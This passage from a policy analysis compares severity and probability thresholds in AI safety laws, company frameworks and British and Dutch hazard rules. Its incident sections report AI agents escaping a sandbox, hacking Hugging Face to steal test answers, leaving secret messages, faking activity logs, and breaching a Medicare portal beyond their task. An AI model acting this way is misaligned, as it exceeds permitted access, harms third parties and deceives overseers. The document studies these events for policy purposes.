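- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
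- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is therefore enough, whether or not anyone lost control of the system. The hypothetical chemical attack would very likely qualify if a court accepted that the model's help led at least indirectly to the deaths. The threshold for "serious" harm to property is open to argument, but most people would surely set it far below $1 billion.

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission approved in 2025 as an adequate way to comply, the first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health or property. Cybersecurity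 breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, including by the model itself.

On that reading, a developer has to report the theft of a model even if no one has yet used it to cause injury. This goes somewhat further than the list in the Act, which does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company that rejected the code could dispute the reading.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

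In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit vulnerable software. The agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to an isolated computing environment with no internet access. As Arnold and Llerena describe, the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

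Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reported. Hugging Face also went to the local police before it knew who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). It told the public on July 16, and OpenAI revealed its part on July 21.

California's emergency office did not consider any of this reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force.

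Snow was clearly right about three of the four items. The intrusion injured nobody, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Booth reports that observers regard the intrusion as the first real case of AI loss of control outside a laboratory, but it did not qualify as a reportable loss of control in California.

It is harder to judge whether the agents were deceptive. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but that public information did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. An investigation published in late August by the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research made the case for deception much stronger. According to Mission Local, they found that agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

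The statute exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not faked logs, so the exemption probably does not apply.

The remaining requirement is a material increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy because the actual harm was so limited. The statute's list of catastrophic scenarios includes autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. Hundreds of agents cooperating to attack a real company would surely lead many evaluators to raise their estimate of the likelihood of a billion-dollar attack. But others could reasonably answer that stealing test answers is little evidence of a risk of harm on that scale. A reporting rule seems poorly designed if two careful readers can study an event like this for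 weeks and still disagree about whether anyone had to report it.

Snow gave his view before METR and Redwood published, so he did not take the faked logs into account. A spokesperson for his office defended the narrow scope to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. That is plausible but not certain, because SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, counted a model's unrequested autonomous behavior as an incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

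OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's attorney general subpoenaed the company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and later sued it, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state could act without an incident report only because two companies had already publicly disclosed what happened.

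No public record shows that OpenAI filed an incident report with California about the hack, or a serious-incident report with the EU's AI Office. In California, this doesn't prove much, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state's emergency office must instead publish anonymized annual summaries. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page in its register of agency reports, lists the first summary as due on January 1, 2027. In Europe, OpenAI could also argue that the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, although one of the two models involved had already been released.

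### The Medicare portal breach

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

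The dates of what followed come from Information Age's timeline of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament:

- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public.
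- On September 11, about 36 hours later, the agency's staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- On September 15, they confirmed that the vulnerability was real.

The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email. By then roughly three months had passed since the breach.

The email appears to have been voluntary. The breach caused no injury and no damage close to $1 billion, and nothing in the published account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI, so the breach fits none of California's four items. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, though the government plans to introduce one in 2027. There is no public record of a report to California or the EU about the breach.

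If the breach had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it on August 12, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on August 15 and California's deadline on August 27, both well before September 10. Neither would have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's own record of it, because both deadlines run from discovery. A developer that never reviews its old test runs will never miss such a deadline, so the deadline gives it no reason to look harder.

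Where the report went would also have mattered. California's ordinary incident reports go to a state office, which may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The statute does not list foreign governments as recipients. China's rules at least specify who must be told about an accident at each step. OpenAI sent news of a foreign government breach to a public inbox that nobody read for a day and a half.

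### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Both intrusions were near misses of a kind. Booth points out that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have had much worse consequences than the attack on Hugging Face.

Near misses are often the only evidence an agency has when it is trying to prevent disasters. Suppose that catastrophes happen once every 50 years on average, with 20 near misses for each. An agency that hears only about catastrophes has an 82% chance of hearing nothing in ten years, and a 67% chance even if the danger doubles, so it can learn very little from a decade without reports about whether the danger is growing. An agency that also receives reports of near misses can expect four of them in ten years, or eight if the danger doubles. Eight reports would be a reason to investigate, though not proof that the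 danger had doubled.

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made much the same mistake. In September 1977, a relief valve of the same general kind stuck open there, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they misread their instruments. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. A reporting rule based on deaths or property damage would have missed the Davis-Besse event. The federal regulator did know about it, though, so a low reporting threshold is not enough unless someone also understands the report and passes on the lesson.

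Reporting rules risk collecting too much. AI agents constantly do odd things, and a developer that runs billions of tests could send a small state office more trivial reports than it can handle. Near misses are also useful only if they share causes with the disasters people want to prevent. An agent that fakes a screenshot to finish a chore may or may not reveal anything about a future cyberattack.

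Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report the events most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. Companies would have to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm resulted. To limit the burden, they could report many events periodically, and in some cases combine and anonymize them. An agency with rulemaking power could stop requiring reports of a type of event once people understood it well enough.

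Their proposal would probably have captured both intrusions, and a short report on each would have taken OpenAI very little work. The proposal would also fit the aim that *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes for SB 53, to produce evidence about AI risks while policymakers are still deciding how to respond. An agency could then use the line of 50 people or $1 billion to help decide which reports deserve a full investigation, much as China uses its tiers, rather than to determine which events must be reported.

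## Frontier AI laws: a line that defines a risk to be managed

The California, New York and Illinois acts use the line of more than 50 people or $1 billion mainly to define catastrophic risk, and only to a minor extent for incident reporting. That definition determines what the largest AI developers must plan for, assess and publish before anything goes wrong.

### The three acts

So far only California's act is in force. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended version copies most of California's text. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also removed the requirement for a yearly outside audit and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10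 million to $1 million. Illinois then adopted much the same text but required an audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025, amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but risk plan and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
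| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

These penalties are small for companies of this size. Even for a developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. California's cap applies to each violation, but the act doesn't explain how to count violations, so the total for a developer that ignored its plan for a year is hard to predict. The penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that releases a model without the required report breaks the law but faces no penalty under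 those clauses.

In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. Under the New York State Senate's text, the statement has to identify only the company, its addresses, its owners and its contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but the developer doesn't have to disclose anything about the model's safety. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, plus any fees the company owes.

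Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced similar bills, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish safety plans. But the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would override all three state acts on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post from July 2026.

### The definition of catastrophic risk, phrase by phrase

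The three acts define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the acts define neither word. "Foreseeable" presumably excludes dangers that no careful developer could have anticipated, which is a real limit for a technology whose abilities often surprise its developers. "Material" excludes remote possibilities, but the acts set no probability.

The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The definition can therefore cover risks from a model that a company stores and uses internally but never releases.

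The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only or main cause. If a terrorist buys the ingredients, builds the device and chooses the target, a model that supplied a missing step in the chemistry could still have contributed materially.

Then comes the severity line: one incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of property damage. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of these things:

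- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The condition about oversight oddly seems to exclude some attacks because a person supervised the model. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to attack a bank and destroys $2 billion worth of data. The harm fits the definition if the model planned and ran the attack alone, but apparently not if a gang member supervised every step. A lawyer might argue that a criminal's supervision isn't "meaningful human oversight", but the acts contain no such qualification. For chemical weapons, it makes no difference how closely a person supervises the model.

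Most accidents are outside the definition too. Suppose an AI coding agent writes a faulty update for a power grid, the grid fails in a heatwave and 200 people die. The model did what its user asked, so it didn't evade anyone's control. The mistake wasn't murder or a cyberattack, and nobody built a weapon. The death toll is four times the threshold, but a developer could reasonably conclude that its risk plan doesn't have to cover this kind of accident.

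The definition also has three exclusions. One covers information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form", so a model that only repeats a recipe from a chemistry textbook adds no catastrophic risk under the definition. The public source cannot be another foundation model, so a developer cannot defend its chatbot by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers. The exclusion is harder to apply to a model that finds the errors in someone's failed experiment, because textbooks don't diagnose individual experiments.

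Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use. The last covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion seems redundant, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

### From the line to the developer's own plan

A large frontier developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework, a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. California's act, which AGORA reproduces, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. For example, the developer has to explain how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft.

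California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Neither phrase sets a minimum standard. The duty gets its force from the requirement that the developer then comply with what it has written.

Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models. Company A promises in its framework that any model able to guide a biology student through making a pathogen will have filters against such requests. Company B promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards", then considers filters and decides against them. Both release their models without filters, exposing the public to the same risk. A faces a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, while B has probably complied with its own.

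This gives a developer a reason to promise less. A developer can also change its promises, and California gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. Read literally, the law would let a company discover on March 1 that a model fails its release test, loosen the test on March 2, release the model on March 3 and publish the change at the end of the month. The company would have to disclose some of this at release, in a public report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results.

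The definition also sets the scope of several smaller duties. A frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. In California, employees who work on these risks are specially protected if they report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. An employee who foresees a danger to only 30 people would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, or show that the company had broken the act in another way.

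### Do the acts make developers prevent catastrophes?

The Illinois act requires a developer to publish certain information by the time it releases a model. The developer doesn't have to convince anyone that the model is safe, and no agency approves the release. Some descriptions make these acts sound much stronger than they are. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026), for example, describes the Illinois act as forcing the largest companies to prove their systems are safe before release.

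The binding sections of California's AI safety law contain no general duty of care, although Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that the catastrophic risk standard creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". The legislature wrote in its findings that collective safety depends partly on "due care", but in the same sentence it described its intent as creating more transparency.

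Brookings may still be right indirectly. The act leaves duties under other laws intact, so victims could bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the company's published framework as evidence of what it knew. But the duty would come from general negligence law, which predates SB 53.

The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes the California act as "aimed at preventing" catastrophic risk, which is more defensible because the phrase refers to a purpose rather than a legal duty.

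*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the opposite complaint, arguing that a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. That probably goes too far. A framework has to consist of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so the Attorney General could argue that a page announcing inaction isn't a framework. But a company could get past that objection with a few pages of weak protocols, and the group is right that the act doesn't require the commitments to be sufficient.

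In the same document, the group called New York's RAISE Act a better model because it required reasonable safety protocols. Four months later, New York replaced that requirement with California's.

Illinois comes closest to checking what companies actually do. It requires an audit, which no other US jurisdiction does, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

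The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

This audit should catch a company that ignores its own framework, but it is much less likely to catch one whose framework is bad. If a framework allowed release whenever the estimated chance of a catastrophe was below 1 in 10, an auditor could confirm that the company had estimated the chance at 1 in 12 and followed its procedure. The auditor might object in the recommendations, but the act does not let auditors set a stricter limit.

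The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, makes a respectable case for starting with mandated transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. If legislators had fixed a safety test in 2025, it might well be useless by now. The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues makes a related case: companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk practices and then verifies what they report.

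California's act is weak on verification. It gives no agency an express power to inspect a model or demand an audit, so the Attorney General has to rely on general powers of investigation. New York's new office can at least write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could perhaps ask developers to publish the probability of catastrophe they are willing to accept. A cap on that probability would be harder to justify, because the office's power to write rules is for carrying out a transparency law.

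### How companies translate the line

Developers cannot directly test whether a new model will kill more than 50 people, so they work backward from a level of harm to a way it could happen, then to the abilities a model would need, and finally to tests for those abilities. The result is a capability threshold, the point at which a model can do something dangerous enough that the company promises extra safeguards.

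The largest developers wrote such frameworks before any state required them, and some set much higher severity thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave similar figures as examples of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's researchers chose not to set a figure in a 2025 paper on their approach to safety.

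| | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No figure | No figure |

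If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people, these company figures are about 40 times the statutory one. The companies' monetary figures are at least 200 times the statutory one. A framework limited to harm on the companies' scale would leave out many events that the acts cover, such as an attack that killed 500 people. Because the acts impose their own definition of catastrophic risk, a large developer can no longer limit its plan to the higher figures.

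The difference matters less once a company defines the harm in terms of what a model can do. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological and chemical weapons was whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Anthropic's, from the same year, was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. Neither threshold specifies a number of deaths, and a model that can help a novice make nerve gas could contribute to 60 deaths or to 6,000.

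The threshold probably matters more for cyberattacks. Many more attackers could plausibly cause $2 billion in damage than $200 billion, so the lower threshold should lead a developer to worry about less capable models.

These plans are often vague about how much risk a company will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept in both probability and severity. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. This makes the word "foreseeable" in the statutory definition more worrying, because a company that doesn't look for new dangers will foresee fewer of them.

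The scores call for some caution. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and their criteria follow a scheme whose lead author is also on the team. They took much of their standard from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices, and they graded documents rather than conduct. Still, a company that matched the best-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so impossible demands don't fully explain the low scores.

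The wording they found also makes enforcement difficult. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to consider something. California can penalize a company for breaking its framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

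### An outside review without a severity line

A review of a DeepMind safety case shows what can happen when a company doesn't define a severity threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, DeepMind's researchers published one arguing that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation.

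*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little involvement from DeepMind. They soon hit a basic problem because the safety case did not define "severe harm".

DeepMind's other paper was of limited help. It placed a self-driving car crash below the threshold for severe harm and human extinction above it. It left everything in between for society to decide, saying the choice "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide". The reviewers replied that when society has not reached a consensus, the developer has to state what scale of harm its safety case covers.

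They therefore wrote their own definition. They looked at the figures in the RAISE Act and at a British government scale on which severe harm begins at 101 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds in economic damage. They settled on more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths (twice the RAISE Act's number) or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The choice of figure affected one of the reviewers' main criticisms. DeepMind argued that because people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, a scheming AI would need to be about as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do so. The reviewers offered a counterexample that involved no stealth, the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone.

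That outage counts as severe harm if the line is $1 billion, but the British losses are far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's 2025 framework, and using that line makes the counterexample much weaker. The reviewers' other main counterexample, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls short even of their own line. DeepMind and its critics could therefore agree on the facts of these accidents and still disagree about whether the accidents disprove the claim.

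The review doesn't show that DeepMind released a dangerous model. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as exploratory research, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model. The reviewers also raised objections that don't depend on a figure, for example that DeepMind had not specified which employees would use the model or who would oversee them.

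### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a number of deaths or dollars. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on one model.

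The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers much more than the American definition. A model that helped to manipulate millions of voters could pose a systemic risk without injuring anyone or damaging any property. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. This threshold helps determine which models are covered, not how severe a harm must be.

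The European duty is also more direct. Providers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, not just describe their approach to them. Under the voluntary code of practice, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and agrees to go ahead with a model only if the risk meets them. California's act has a severity line but doesn't directly require any particular amount of mitigation, and it has no equivalent to the code's rule unless a company writes one into its framework. As the European rules show, a law can require mitigation without a severity line.

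The drawback of the European approach is that much depends on how a few words are interpreted. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* makes this point about the Act's reporting duty, which depends on what counts as a "serious incident". "Significant impact" in the definition of systemic risk is at least as open to argument. A company and a regulator could spend months arguing over whether a risk of 80 deaths qualifies, whereas the American threshold immediately settles whether the risk is large enough.

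### What the number adds

The American figure prevents a company from choosing its own definition of catastrophic risk. Before SB 53, a developer could have reserved the word "catastrophic" for events that killed a million people and truthfully reported that its models posed no such risk. In California, it must now assess the risk of much smaller disasters, and the Attorney General can test a claim of no catastrophic risk against a fixed definition. Frameworks from different companies are also easier to compare because they must all address harm above the same threshold.

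A common threshold also gives outside reviewers a starting point. If DeepMind had tied its claim to the statutory figure, Barrett and colleagues would have had less to invent, and the company could not have objected that its critics had picked a convenient number. The scenarios are still too narrow to fully define severe harm, since an accident like the CrowdStrike outage would probably fit none of them, even if an AI model had written the faulty update.

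The threshold does not limit the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 in 100 chance every year of causing harm above the threshold. The chance of at least one such catastrophe in ten years is about 40%. If each developer's yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, the ten-year chance is 0.5%. A 1 in 100 chance is surely "material", so the developers would have to address it in their frameworks. But they could decide to accept it, and none of the three acts would require them to reduce it.

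## From harm counted to harm forecast

A law that requires people to prevent disasters needs to specify a probability as well as a severity threshold, because almost any large technology could kill more than 50 people if enough went wrong. Three hypothetical activities show the effect of leaving the probability out.

| Activity | Yearly chance of an accident | Deaths in the accident | Expected deaths a year | Over a 50-death line? |
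|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old ferry | 1 in 10 | 40 | 4 | No |
| Fuel depot | 1 in a million | 60 | 0.00006 | Yes |
| Laboratory | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 | Yes |

An accident's expected deaths are its yearly chance of happening multiplied by the number of people it would kill, or the average yearly toll over a very long time. The ferry's expected toll is about 67,000 times the depot's, but a 50-death threshold excludes the ferry. The threshold also treats the depot and the laboratory alike, although the laboratory's expected toll is about 1.7 million times the depot's.

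A legislature could add a limit on the exceedance probability, P(X ≥ s) in the earlier notation, which is the chance that harm will reach the severity line over a stated period. If the limit were 1 in 100,000 a year, the law would cover the laboratory but not the depot. It still wouldn't cover the ferry, whose chance of killing more than 50 people is zero. It would also treat the laboratory the same as one with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of killing only 60 people.

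Leaving out the ferry may be deliberate, because ordinary ferry regulations can deal with it and a special law for catastrophes doesn't have to cover everything. Treating the depot and the laboratory alike is harder to defend.

### F-N curves

Safety engineers often deal with this problem by drawing an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the number of accidents per year that they expect to kill N or more people.

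Suppose a chemical site could have three kinds of accident:

- one that kills 10 people, expected once in 2,000 years
- one that kills 60, expected once in 20,000 years
- one that kills 300, expected once in a million years

All three kill at least 10 people, so F at N = 10 is the sum of their frequencies, about 1 in 1,800 a year. Only the larger two kill at least 50, so F at N = 50 is about 1 in 19,600. At N = 300 it is 1 in a million. Adding up F at N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the site's expected deaths, here 0.0083 a year, so the curve contains both the exceedance probability for every possible severity line and the expected harm. (For events this rare, a yearly frequency and a yearly probability are practically the same number.)

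A regulator can then draw a limit on the same graph and check whether the site's curve stays below it. The limit allows small accidents to happen more often than large ones, and whether the law applies does not depend on any single number of deaths.

### The British and Dutch limits

Britain's figure comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 document by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on a political decision about Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived beside several large industrial installations. Parliament discussed the danger, and after some improvements ministers judged it just tolerable.

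The Netherlands has had a "guide value" since 1993. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale projectbesluiten* (2023), a policy rule of the province of South Holland, puts it at 1 in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100 or more. The formula is F = 0.001/N², where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. For 50 or more deaths, it gives 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than the British figure.

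HSE gave only one point. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites, extended that point to a line by assuming that an accident with ten times the deaths should be ten times rarer, or F = 0.01/N. The Dutch formula requires such an accident to be a hundred times rarer, so the gap between the British and Dutch limits widens as accidents get larger.

| Deaths | British limit, extended | Dutch guide value | Dutch value is stricter by |
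|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 times |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 times |

The invented chemical site would meet the British limit comfortably but exceed the Dutch value at 50 deaths by a factor of about 130.

The British line, applied far beyond its intended use, also sorts the three activities much better than a threshold based on severity alone. The ferry is 400 times over the limit, the laboratory is 10,000 times over, and the depot is well under. All three would fail the Dutch formula, though the depot would exceed its limit only by a factor of about four.

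Part of the disagreement is about whether 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents. HSE lawyers have argued that judgements about costly precautions should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go", according to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*. Because research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight, the guidance for inspectors later moved away from doing so and towards using expected deaths as the measure. The Dutch formula still gives large accidents a great deal of extra weight.

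The two limits also differ in scope. The British limit covers a whole industrial activity, such as one company's site, a pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. The Dutch value also applies to each industrial activity, but for transport it applies to each kilometre of route and is ten times looser. If a 50-kilometre route just met the Dutch value on every kilometre, its total risk would just reach the British limit at 50 deaths.

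### Reference points, not legal limits

Neither figure is a binding limit. HSE called its criteria guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense" and warned that the 1 in 5,000 figure might not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports crowd. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors that its policy was not to enforce reductions in a risk that was too high only because many people might die at once. HSE estimated at one point that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the 1 in 5,000 figure. The binding duty is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, so a site that meets the figure can still break the law if it has skipped a cheap precaution.

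The Dutch figure has lost some of its legal standing. The new Environment Act, which took effect on January 1, 2024, no longer prescribes the F-N calculation, according to a fact sheet from the Dutch public safety institute, NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020). Authorities must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. This duty applies in "attention areas" around dangerous activities, according to a draft decree, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026). The Dutch rule for the risk to an individual is stricter. It is based on a 1 in a million yearly chance of death, which is a binding limit in some cases.

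South Holland, which includes the port of Rotterdam, chose to keep testing projects against the guide value. When a project exceeds it, the province looks for safer alternatives and further precautions but doesn't insist that the project meet the value. It mainly tries to stop the risk from growing.

Copying either number into an AI law would be a mistake, because both were chosen with tanks, pipelines and the people living near them in mind. But both governments wrote down a probability, so an operator, a neighbour and an inspector could argue about the same figure.

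### What "foreseeable and material" implies

In the three state AI acts, the words "foreseeable" and "material" take the place of p, the probability at which the duty begins. The threshold depends mostly on "material", because people can foresee very improbable events, such as winning a lottery.

For harm to 50 people, the British limit would suggest a p of 1 in 5,000 a year, and the Dutch value 1 in 2.5 million. HSE's withdrawn guidance assumed that societal risks became broadly acceptable at about a hundredth of the intolerable level, which would be around 1 in 500,000. A risk above 1 in 5,000 would be very hard to call immaterial if a government considers the same risk from a chemical works intolerable. Below 1 in 500,000, a developer would have a decent argument that the risk was too small to count. The acts give no real guidance on risks between those two figures.

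The acts also don't specify the period over which to measure the risk. If a developer has five models, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over three years is about 1 in 670. The developer could describe the danger with either number, and 1 in 10,000 sounds much less material.

Courts might decide that the required probability falls as the possible harm grows. American securities law already works somewhat like this. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain future event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If courts read the AI acts the same way, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths could be material even if the same chance of 60 deaths was not. This seems the better reading, because a fixed probability threshold would treat those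 two risks alike. But it would make the law harder to predict, and a developer might reasonably object that a case about disclosure to investors has little to do with pathogens.

For now, each developer has to choose its own p. A poor choice may do limited damage as long as the main consequence is a published plan, but it would matter far more if crossing the threshold could lead to a stop order.

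### Weighing risks against benefits

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill from July 2026, keeps the words "foreseeable and material" and doesn't define them either. But it adds a second test that explicitly uses probability. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

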